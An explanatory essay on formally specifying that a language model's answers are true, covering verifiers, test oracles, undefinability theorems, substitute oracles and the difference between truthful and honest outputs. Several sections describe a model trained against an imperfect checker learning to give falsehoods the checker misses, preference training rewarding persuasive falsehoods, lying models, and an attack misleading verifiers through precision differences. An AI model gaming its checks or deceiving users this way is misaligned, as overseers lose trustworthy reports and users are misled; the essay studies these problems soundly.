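# Specifying that an AI system's outputs are true: the test oracle problem for truthfulness over input regions

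## What a verifier needs before it can check that outputs are true

Neural network verification tries to prove that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, whereas a proof also covers the inputs in the set that nobody has tried. Most of the field's successes concern fairly small networks, such as ones that advise pilots or classify images. For language models that answer questions in ordinary prose, an obvious property to want is that the answers are true. To state that property for a verifier, someone has to supply a rule that separates true answers from false ones, and for most questions nobody has such a rule. Software testers have worked on a more general version of this difficulty, the test oracle problem, since the late 1970s.

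### The verification question

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts them through a long chain of simple operations to produce another list of numbers, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with a network small enough to write on one line:

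f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

One node doubles the input and adds one; the next replaces any negative result with zero. A language model is a function of the same sort, only vastly larger. It turns a prompt, encoded as numbers, into scores for the next fragment of text, and repeats this until the answer is finished. If the software always picks the highest-scoring fragment, the prompt fixes the answer, and f(x) can stand for the text that the model returns for prompt x. (Chat products usually pick at random among the high-scoring fragments, in which case each prompt has a spread of possible answers.)

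A verifier takes a network together with a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which the outputs ought to meet. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as deciding whether

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The property holds if, for every input x that satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q. For the one-line network above, suppose P is "x lies between −1 and 1" and Q is "the output is at most 3". Then 2x + 1 runs from −1 to 3, so the output runs from 0 to 3, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once. If the limit is lowered to 2, the property fails, and the input 0.75 is a counterexample because its output is 2.5.

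The inputs that satisfy P make up an input region, a set defined by a rule rather than by a list of its members. The oldest benchmark in the field concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of another aircraft's approach (distance, angles, speeds) and return one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it, including that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. A verifier can check this property because both the condition and the required output can be written as limits on numbers.

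Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves the property for every input in the region or returns a counterexample. Many exact verifiers use branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes step by step. The program first computes a quick-to-compute overestimate, which is a set that contains every output the region can produce and usually some that it cannot. If the whole overestimate satisfies Q, the property holds. If part of it does not, the network may still never produce an output that violates Q, so the program runs the suspected input through the real network. If the resulting output violates Q, the program has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the process on each.

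A small example shows why splitting the input region helps. Let g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and let Q be "the output is at most 1.5". Each term lies between 0 and 1, so an estimate that treats them separately allows a sum of up to 2, which violates Q. This is a false alarm, because the output never exceeds 1. If the region is split at zero, the first term is always 0 on the negative half and the second is always 0 on the positive half, so the sum is at most 1 on both halves, which proves Q.

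Researchers usually call such a verifier "complete". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Incomplete methods can also return "unknown", as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains. "Exact" is a less confusing name, because "complete" means something different for oracles.

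A finite running time can still be very long. For the most popular kinds of network and property, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes scaling beyond a few million neurons as a challenge in practice. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the largest network in that year's benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The benchmarks' sentence classifier had about 4,000, whereas large language models have billions. The network that a verifier analyses can also differ from the one that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between full-precision models and their deployed versions to mislead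 verifiers.

Even if engineers removed all these obstacles, the verifier would still need a Q. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that formal verification is "only as sound as its specification."

The competition can settle disputes between verifiers because Q is written as a formula about numbers. The organisers generally do not know in advance whether a given property holds. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by producing an input. The organisers then run the network on that input and check the output against Q. If Q were "the output is true", they might still be unable to tell which verifier was right, even with the input and output in front of them.

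### Test oracles

Albarghouthi recounts that in 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes the factorial function, which has an exact mathematical definition. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove neural networks correct in the same way, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. Seshia, Desai and colleagues likewise call it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception (*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

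Verification researchers therefore work with properties weaker than full correctness. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the output. A typical specification takes an image with a human label and requires the network to give the same label to all images within a small distance. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* calls this practice "data as specification". The only judgements about correctness in such a specification are the label at the centre of the region and the assumption that it is also right for the neighbouring images. That assumption is reasonable when the images look identical to a person, but not for questions, where changing one word can change the right answer.

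Software testers face this difficulty each time they run a program and have to decide whether its output is right. They decide using a test oracle, a term that first appeared in Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a later survey, quoted in Developsense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output. It might be a table, hand-calculated values, simulation results, or an informal description of what the program should do.

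*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it correctly returns "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The tester has to get this knowledge from somewhere, and Mughal and Bilal think the source matters more than the form of the check. They judge an oracle's authority by what one would point to when defending its verdict.

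Sometimes a verifier has no reference to check an output against. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but is impractical to use. The clearest examples are programs that people write to find an unknown answer. People often use language models for the same purpose.

Barr, Harman and colleagues defined these ideas in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), and the field now uses their definitions. A test oracle D is a partial function from a record of a test (what the tester did and how the system responded) to true or false. "Partial" means that D may be undefined for some records. For a model that answers questions, the record is the prompt x and the output y, and D(x, y) is true, false or undefined. In their example, the system squares its input, and one formula, o = i²,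 separates right from wrong for infinitely many pairs of input i and output o.

Barr and colleagues also define an ideal, the ground truth oracle G, which has a verdict for every record and is always right. They add that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Its use is to measure real oracles against. For a record a:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever D accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is correct, D accepts.

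It is easy to achieve soundness or completeness alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, observe that the oracles people use in practice are rarely sound, because an oracle often checks only part of a program's behavior and misses faults in the rest. An oracle can also be incomplete because it is too precise. In their example, an oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the application needs nothing more exact.

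If D is sound, a proof that D accepts f(x) for every x in a region shows that all those outputs are correct. If D is only complete, the proof leaves open whether any of them is. When the verifier instead finds an x for which D rejects f(x), completeness guarantees that the output is wrong. With soundness alone, the output may be a correct answer that D failed to recognise. Inputs for which D has no verdict must be removed from the region before the proof can start, because the property being verified is undefined there.

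The soundness of an oracle is separate from the soundness of a verifier. A sound verifier never reports that a formula holds when it does not. But if that formula is an unsound oracle, the verifier may correctly prove that every output passes even though some outputs are false.

### Truthful, honest, and the symbol without a definition

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define two properties of an AI system's statements in logical notation, with S ranging over statements:

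Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. Both definitions describe the extreme case, and Evans and colleagues accept that a system they would call truthful in practice will occasionally be wrong. They also point out that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies both definitions. A specification for a question-answering model must therefore also require an answer and define whether "I don't know" counts as one.

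Each formula contains a predicate that is not built into any verifier. For honesty, that predicate is "believes". *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats checking it as a test oracle problem in its own right, because a tester can see what a model reported and how the task turned out, but cannot tell from either what the model judged to be true when it made the report.

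For truthfulness, the predicate to check is "is_true". Evans and colleagues take a minimal view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This view is hard to dispute, but it gives the verifier nothing to compute, because it defines when a sentence is true without providing a way to find out whether it is.

Combined with the verification question, truthfulness over a region becomes the truth specification:

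∀x ∈ X: T(x, f(x)) = 1

X is the input region, f is the model, and T is the truth function, which takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is true and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Cordeiro and colleagues, P(x) is "x belongs to X", and T takes the place of Q. Their Q depends only on the output, but whether an answer is true also depends on the question. For example, "1947" is the right birth year for some people and wrong for everyone else. Seshia and colleagues state postconditions in the more general form Q(x, y), which can depend on both the input and the output. Verification tools have not always supported this form. One competition benchmark has a property that compares outputs with inputs, and its designers had to add a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer so that the specification could refer to them.

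That problem had an engineering fix. X is a rule that someone can write in one line, and f is a file of numbers on a disk, but T has no definition. It is the ground truth oracle of Barr and colleagues, applied to questions and answers.

### Three regions

How much of the truth function T a person can write down depends on the questions. One example is the set of prompts "What is a times b?" for all three-digit numbers a and b. There are 900 choices for each number, so there are 810,000 prompts. T can be computed for all of them by finding the number in the answer and comparing it with the product, which is 56,088 for 123 and 456.

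The only difficulty is a small one, reading the answer from the text. An oracle that accepts only a bare numeral is sound but not complete, because it rejects the true answer "fifty-six thousand and eighty-eight". An oracle that accepts any text containing the right numeral is not sound, because it accepts the false answer "Some people say 56,088, but it is 56,188". A careful programmer can deal with both problems. The region is also small enough to do without a verifier, since running a deterministic model on all 810,000 prompts and checking each answer is a proof. With ten-digit numbers there would be 81 quintillion prompts, far too many to run, but T would be just as short.

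The next example is the question "In what year was this person born?", asked about everyone with an entry in some encyclopedia. This question nearly always has a definite true answer. A verifier could receive one of Howden's tables, with a name and a year in each row, and the rule that an answer passes if it matches the year in that person's row.

Such a table has gaps, and the oracle can't give a verdict where the year is missing. The table also has errors. If it lists 1847 for a woman born in 1846, the oracle accepts the false answer "1847" and rejects the true answer "1846", so this one row makes the oracle neither sound nor complete. For ancient figures, the entry may be only "about 60 BC", and whoever writes the oracle has to decide whether to accept 58 BC. An exact verifier could still use the table to prove or refute that the model agrees with the encyclopedia on every birth year the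 encyclopedia records, but a model that had learned the woman's correct birth year from a better source would fail.

The third region consists of the question "Will this policy reduce unemployment?" for a long list of policies. The wording leaves out the time frame and the baseline for comparison. Adding them does not produce an answer, because nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the policy, and economists who look at the same figures disagree. There is no table of answers to copy and no formula that experts would agree on.

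A verifier could still check outputs against a substitute for truth, such as the majority opinion of a panel or the forecasts of a particular economic model. It could also check that reworded versions of a question get the same answer, or that the answers match those of a second, separately built system. Another language model could act as judge, though the only justification for its verdicts may be what it learned in training. (Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles for ordinary software, and just over half reached verdicts without any specification.) Each of these gives the verifier a definite property to check, but a proof would establish only that the answers agree with the panel, with the forecasts or with one another.

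Because people often do not know what is false, Evans and colleagues propose a weaker standard, under which an AI system must avoid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that it could feasibly have recognised as such. For a region of policies, the verifier would then lack probabilities instead of truth values, and someone would have to supply a probability for every policy on the list.

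## Theory: why no verifier has the truth function

For three-digit multiplication, T is missing only because nobody has written it, and a programmer could do so in an afternoon. For most other questions, there are four arguments that the obstacle is more fundamental. The arguments from indeterminate statements and imperfect substitutes are stronger than those from circularity and computability, which establish less than they seem to, at least about the regions a verifier would meet in practice.

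### Circularity

Someone with a program that computes T could answer a question x by listing the possible answers, running T(x, y) on each, and returning the first y that T accepts. This procedure would never err, so there would be little reason to train a network or verify one.

This argument is stronger when a question has few possible answers. "Will this policy reduce unemployment?" has two, so anyone who could check the answer could also give it. A birth year has at most a few thousand, which a computer can try almost instantly. For questions like these, checking is about as hard as answering, so the argument holds.

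When there are too many possible answers to try, checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For example, a model might claim that a table of numbers C is the product of two other tables, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of n zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, and 20 repetitions leave less than one chance in a million of missing it. For n = 1,000, that is 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The idea goes back to Rusins Freivalds's *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (1977), which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites. Programs that check mathematical proofs benefit from a similar difference,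 since a proof can take years to find and seconds to check.

Even where T is easy to compute, a proof about the network can be useful. A calculator can multiply three-digit numbers, for example, but it still matters whether a language model multiplies them correctly when it gives tax advice.

The circularity causes the most trouble on the questions where people most want help. Evans and colleagues argue that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the AI system they evaluate. Evaluators who can't verify a claim must either penalise it, which denies users the benefit of the system's better understanding, or assume it is correct, which lets the system lie freely. Evans and colleagues compare these evaluators to a hunter-gatherer who has to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Experiments can sometimes make up for a lack of understanding, as when scientists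 test a single prediction by AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a verifier needs a function it can apply to every protein in a region, and laboratory experiments don't provide one.

### Computability

T might still be definable, even if it were slow or impractical to compute. Tarski, in *Truth and Proof* (1969), shows how to write a definition of truth for a language with finitely many sentences. If the only sentences are "snow is white" and "grass is red", then a sentence x is true if and only if x is "snow is white" and snow is white, or x is "grass is red" and grass is red. With a thousand sentences, the definition has a thousand clauses. Like the minimal view of truth that Evans and colleagues take, it gives no way to find out which sentences are true. In Tarski's example, finding out whether the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point still requires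 geometry.

In richer languages, the liar paradox causes problems even for the definition. "This sentence is false" is true if and only if it is false. A user could ask a language model a version of it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the model answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so its answer is false. If it answers "no", it has done what it denied, so that answer is also false, and T rejects both.

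Tarski's undefinability theorem carries the paradox over into arithmetic. Logicians can give every sentence of a formal language its own number, so that formulas about numbers also describe sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theorem for any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic. The language of F has no formula Tr for which F proves, for every sentence A of that language,

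Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

where ⌜A⌝ is the number of A. To see why, suppose there were such a formula. A standard result, the diagonalization lemma, makes it possible to construct a sentence L for which F proves

L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝)

In effect, L is true exactly when Tr does not apply to it. But Tr was supposed to satisfy Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together these equivalences give L ↔ ¬L, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent. By a similar argument, no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic.

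It follows that no program can sort the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones. Every set of numbers that a program can decide has an arithmetical formula that defines it, so a program that decided truth would yield a formula that defined truth, and no such formula exists.

T can be uncomputable even when the sentences involved look simple. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions in integers, and x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, much of it by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no general method decides whether an equation built from integers and any number of unknowns by addition and multiplication has an integer solution. T is therefore not computable on a region that contains this question for every such equation. A search through the possible values will eventually confirm any true "yes" by finding a solution, but no procedure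 confirms every true "no".

Several recent papers apply results of this type to AI systems. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard, a program that inspects a language model's outputs and blocks the forbidden ones. They prove that if the model can produce any finite text, an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm decides which texts are forbidden. No algorithm decides which statements of arithmetic are false, so every guard meant to block false ones misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every falsehood also blocks infinitely many truths. In testing terms, no computable oracle for arithmetic is both sound and complete.

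Allowing the system to answer "I don't know" helps only to a limited extent. A system that always abstains never errs, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. For a standard formal theory of arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes, even if it may give any answer to the remaining sentences. Some weaker theories do have algorithms that settle every question, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary algebra of the real numbers. Imamura adds that we cannot infer from the existence of such an algorithm whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

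Requiring an AI system to treat equivalent wordings alike also leads to errors. According to *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), there are problems in basic arithmetic on which any AI system that meets this requirement and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. Some other system that doesn't meet the requirement gets the same problems right.

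### Finite regions

The theorems above apply only to infinitely many questions, and a verifier's region never has that many. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 text fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 fragments each, which is far too many to list but still finite. If the region and output length are limited, and every answer is definitely true or false, then a correct table of verdicts exists, and a program can compute T by looking up verdicts in it.

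This holds even if nobody knows what is in the table. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. Amer and colleagues likewise exempt outputs of bounded length from their theorem. They also point out that the theorem puts no lower limit on a guard's average error, since the texts it misjudges may hardly ever come up.

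For finite regions, the obstacle is access to the right table. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study how such access affects detection in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They imagine a collection of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector has to work out whether everything a language model produces is true in the actual world. They prove that this is impossible for most collections if the detector sees only true statements, one after another. Roughly, this is because a statement that has not appeared may be false or may still appear later. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector is then right from some point onwards, although the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. But the labels have to come from someone who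 can already tell true statements from false ones.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, comes closer to the situation of someone who has verified a system and now relies on it. They consider AI systems that may either answer or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim: on every instance of the task it answers correctly or abstains.
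- A group of people trusts the system if every member assumes that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. In the simplest case, the task is to determine whether a given program always halts, and the AI system A is deterministic and always finishes. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program halts, the program goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. That first answer would be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and the program halts.

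Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this reasoning that the program halts, but A itself cannot give that answer. The assumption is necessary because an inaccurate A might have answered "it halts" and sent the program into its loop.

Suppose a verifier proves A accurate over a region that includes this question. Anyone who accepts the proof can then answer a question on which A has to abstain. This limits what A can do but gives no reason to doubt the proof. Training A to handle the troublesome program doesn't remove the limit, because training produces a new system, and someone can write a new troublesome program for it.

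Part of the result carries over to finite problems. For any number of steps N, some program has a short proof that it does not halt within N steps, yet an accurate, trusted, deterministic A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for nearly N steps. Panigrahy and Sharan also try a looser standard than accuracy, which lets a system's probability of answering "halts" differ by up to 0.25 from the program's probability of halting. Any system that meets this standard and always finishes still abstains every time on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

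The theorem depends largely on its strict definition of human-level reasoning, which a system doesn't meet if it misses one contrived instance. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. All their constructions depend on programs that call the AI system itself, and a region of questions about birth years contains no such programs.

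### Statements without a fixed truth value

The correct table exists only if every answer is definitely true or false. This can fail even in mathematics. The continuum hypothesis holds that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Paul Cohen's work in the 1960s established that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove it, so better theorem-proving software will not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether the hypothesis is true, false or without a truth value. To fill in that row of the table, mathematicians would have to agree on a new axiom.

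In ordinary language, the same words can be true on one occasion and false on another. Whether "Yes, the pharmacy here is open" is true depends on where and when someone asks. Tarski defined truth only for formalized languages, in which the form of a sentence fixes its meaning, and he excluded words such as "this" and "here" for that reason. For ordinary language, T needs a third input for the context, and a verifier can use it only if the prompt or another source available to the verifier states the context.

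A proof that a model's answers are true can become outdated, because the world changes while the verified network stays the same. Suppose a verifier proves that a model correctly names the current head of government of every country. After the next change of government, the same model gives a false answer, even though the proof contains no mistake. Putting a date in the question avoids this, but the proof then doesn't cover the undated question that people usually ask.

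Other statements have no sharp line between true and false. Evans and colleagues give the example "It will happen around 2pm" and suggest scoring such statements for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. If a statement is ambiguous, they would score each reading and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. If 90 listeners in 100 think of height, the statement scores 0.9, and someone has to decide whether 0.9 is enough. Evans and colleagues would split a long answer into separate claims and evaluate each in the context of the claims before it. Two competent teams could make these decisions differently and end up with different versions of T, and a verifier might prove the same network truthful under one version and find a counterexample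 under the other.

Contested questions may well have true answers. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wages affect employment, where people can confidently hold opposite views without either side making an obvious error. They suggest treating overconfident answers in either direction as violations and allowing sufficiently tentative ones. An evaluator can apply that rule without knowing the true answer, but the rule tests how confidently the system answers, so a tentative answer can pass even if it favors the wrong view.

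### Proofs about a substitute

Without T, whoever writes the specification has to give the verifier some other oracle D. If the verifier succeeds, it proves

∀x ∈ X: D(x, f(x)) = 1

The truth specification has T in place of D. To get from one to the other, the argument needs one more premise:

∀x ∈ X: D(x, f(x)) = 1 ⇒ T(x, f(x)) = 1

D must be sound on every output that the system gives in the region. This is weaker than soundness as Barr and colleagues define it, because D may accept falsehoods that the system never produces. But the premise allows no exceptions, because the truth specification is false if D accepts even one false output from the system in the region.

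Once the verifier has proved that D accepts every output, the extra premise that D is sound on these outputs is equivalent to the truth specification itself. So the proof helps only if there is a reason to rely on D that does not depend on examining the system's outputs one at a time. For multiplication, the reason is that D computes the product. In a simulated world, engineers can define D from the same model of the world that generates the inputs.

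Spot checks are rarely enough to show that D is accurate across a whole region. Suppose a template generates a billion prompts, and D wrongly accepts a false output on one prompt in 100,000, which would be an excellent error rate for most purposes. If the verifier proves that D accepts all billion outputs, 10,000 of them are still false. To expect less than one false output in the region, the error rate would have to be below one in a billion. To be 95 percent confident of that from random checks alone, auditors would have to examine about three billion outputs, three times as many as the region contains, without finding an error.

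The error rate is also likely to change once developers train the system to satisfy D. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other 100 falsely, and D accepts all the true answers and rejects 99 of the false ones. The developers then train the model until D accepts every answer. The 900 true answers can stay the same. On the other 100 questions, if the model cannot find the truth and D does not accept "I don't know", the only outputs that earn a reward are falsehoods that D fails to recognise. If training succeeds, the model gives 100 such falsehoods, and D, which has not changed, rejects none of them.

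Using a verifier to guide training does not avoid this. Developers could retrain the model on each counterexample until the verifier finds no more, but any false output that remains is then one that D wrongly accepts. The model may instead learn the right answers, or learn to abstain if D accepts abstention, and either outcome is better. The result depends partly on which behavior is easiest to learn. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) identifies a particularly bad case, in which plausible fabrications are easy to generate but hard to verify. The training signal then cannot distinguish truth from fabrication.

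People's approval is an oracle of this sort. Imamura cites research in which human preference data sometimes favoured agreeable or convincingly written answers over truthful ones, and experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to answers that admitted ignorance. Training on such judgements rewards a model for becoming more persuasive, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### How substitutes fall short

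Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by the source of the oracle, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or an obvious failure like a crash. For truth, sorting oracles by how they fall short of T is more useful, because this determines what a proof establishes and what a counterexample means.

| How the oracle falls short | Example | If it accepts every output it can judge | If it rejects |
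|---|---|---|---|
| It covers only some inputs | A table of birth years with gaps but no errors | The outputs on the covered inputs are true, and the others remain unchecked | The output is false |
| It tests something necessary for truth but not sufficient | A paraphrased question must get the same answer | The outputs may all be false | At least one of the compared outputs is false |
| It tests something sufficient for truth but not necessary | A statement of arithmetic must come with a formal proof | The outputs are all true | The output may still be true |

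Tarski's work gives the standard example of a test for truth that is sufficient but not necessary. The axioms of arithmetic are true and the rules of proof preserve truth, so every provable sentence is true. But the liar argument shows that some true sentences are not provable. Formal proof is therefore a sound oracle but not a complete one, and although adding axioms makes more sentences provable, some true sentences always remain unprovable. Tarski regarded proof as one of several "partial criteria of truth".

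Many real oracles fall short in several ways at once, as the encyclopedia's birth years do. A second language model used as a judge may accept falsehoods and reject truths, so its verdict guarantees neither that an output is true nor that it is false.

If two oracles are sound, an oracle that accepts whatever either one accepts is also sound and covers more outputs. Combining tests that are only necessary conditions for truth doesn't guarantee soundness, because a false output can pass them all. For example, a model that has learned a myth can repeat it in every paraphrase and in several languages, with a plausible date.

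### A weaker standard: negligent falsehoods

The weaker standard that Evans and colleagues propose addresses many of these difficulties. A statement violates it if the statement is unacceptably likely to be false (a "suspected" falsehood) and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this (making it "negligent"), regardless of why the system made the statement.

One of their proposals turns this into a test with two scores, each between 0 and 1. The score g comes from a thorough investigation by people and AI tools, with access to everything known about the matter, including facts that came to light after the system made its statement. The score b comes from a group of benchmark AI systems with limited resources, which their developers train to approximate g. A statement is a negligent suspected falsehood if both scores are below a threshold τ. For a region, the requirement becomes

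∀x ∈ X: g(x, f(x)) ≥ τ or b(x, f(x)) ≥ τ

The advantage of this standard is that b is a program. If a verifier could prove that b(x, f(x)) is at least τ for every x in the region, none of the outputs would be negligent, whatever the investigators might have concluded about them, and nobody would need T or a billion investigations. However, the verifier would have to analyse the benchmark systems together with the model, and these are far larger in total than the networks verifiers can handle. Scores also suit vague statements better than a choice between true and false, and the standard leaves room for dissent. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AI system may state that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees.

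However, such a proof would establish only that the benchmark systems rate the outputs as plausible enough. A falsehood that they all miss would pass, and training the model to satisfy them would favour exactly those falsehoods. Evans and colleagues see a related danger in judging a system against others in its field, since systems with similar incentives may make the same false statements. The standard also changes as the benchmark systems improve. An output that was acceptable one year may be negligent the next, so a proof would hold only for a particular version of the benchmark.

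Someone also has to decide what probability counts as "unacceptably likely", and a strict threshold can mean losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time but whose stated confidence is on average about right. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52 percent of its correct answers.

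Whoever controls the investigations also has some control over what AI systems may assert, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the process for censorship or propaganda. To keep mistakes from becoming precedent, they recommend that evaluators treat many of their judgements as provisional and keep re-examining them.

Evans and colleagues doubt that a system could meet even the weaker standard on every input. They expect networks like today's to behave erratically on some inputs and produce falsehoods that almost any other AI system would recognise. For the worst case, they suggest requiring only that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. An evaluator could test this by automatically asking follow-up questions after each false answer and checking whether the system corrects itself.

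## Conceptual analysis and tests: how true outputs relate to honest ones

Suppose someone supplied the truth function T, and a verifier proved that the system's outputs are true for every input in a region. The proof would not establish whether the system is honest, because honesty depends on what the system believes.

### Four combinations of truth and belief

Suppose a language model is asked when the woman whose encyclopedia entry says 1847 was born, and the correct year is 1846. If we assume for now that the model has a belief about her birth year and that someone can read that belief, its answer can be true or false whether or not the model believes it.

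| Answer | The model believes | Description | Truth specification | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 (true) | 1846 | Sincere and correct | Met | Yes |
| 1847 (false) | 1847 | Honest mistake | Violated | Yes |
| 1846 (true) | 1847 | Lucky lie | Met | No |
| 1847 (false) | 1846 | Ordinary lie | Violated | No |

A model that learned the wrong year from an encyclopedia and repeats it makes an honest mistake. A user who wants the right year has good reason to object, but the verifier's counterexample is not evidence of deceit.

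A lie can also happen to be true. In *Can We Be Honest*, published in Miller's Book Review, the philosopher Christian Miller imagines people 4,000 years ago. Those who said the Earth was flat were honest but mistaken. Anyone who called it round to fool a listener was being dishonest, even though the claim was correct. *Honesty and the Truth* (Dougherty, 2024) reports the usual view that truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, but argues against treating honesty as purely subjective.

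A liar whose belief about a yes-or-no question is false will always give the true answer by accident, though this rarely happens when a question has thousands of possible answers. A model that believed the wrong answer to every question in a yes-or-no region, and lied about all of them, would therefore meet the truth specification. This case is contrived, and Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system "almost guaranteed" to be honest. That is plausible on a large and varied region, since a system that is always right probably has the right beliefs.

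A system is undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. So if an undeluded system states a falsehood, it is not honest.

Misleading truths are harder to catch. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) quotes an example from Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary, whom he recently started dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and Mary believes it, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. In the table her reply counts as sincere and correct, so it passes tests for truth and belief even though it deceives John.

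A specification that required a plain "yes" or "no" would catch Mary, but it would not help with another of their examples. Persecutors rowing up a river ask Saint Athanasius where the traitor Athanasius is. He answers "Not far away" and rows past them.

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they leave this out of their main standard because it is too vague. They suggest instead asking the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. A truthful system could not answer "no" if the true answer is "yes". But to verify this over a region, someone would have to extend T to questions about what misleads people, which is much harder than compiling a table of birth years.

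### A second missing function

One could aim at honesty directly, and put a belief function B in the place of T:

∀x ∈ X: B(x, f(x)) = 1

B(x, y) is 1 if the system believes that y is a true answer to x, and 0 otherwise. A specification that uses B accepts false answers the system believes and rejects true answers it doesn't believe. But nobody has a way to compute B either, so testing for honesty also has a test oracle problem.

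T is the same for all systems, so one table of birth years can be used to check any number of models. B belongs to a single system and may change whenever developers retrain it. However, a verifier has the model's weights and prompt, which presumably contain whatever determines its beliefs, whereas T can depend on facts they do not settle, such as what a policy will do to unemployment. The difficulty with B is that nobody can say in general which of the numbers in a model amount to a belief.

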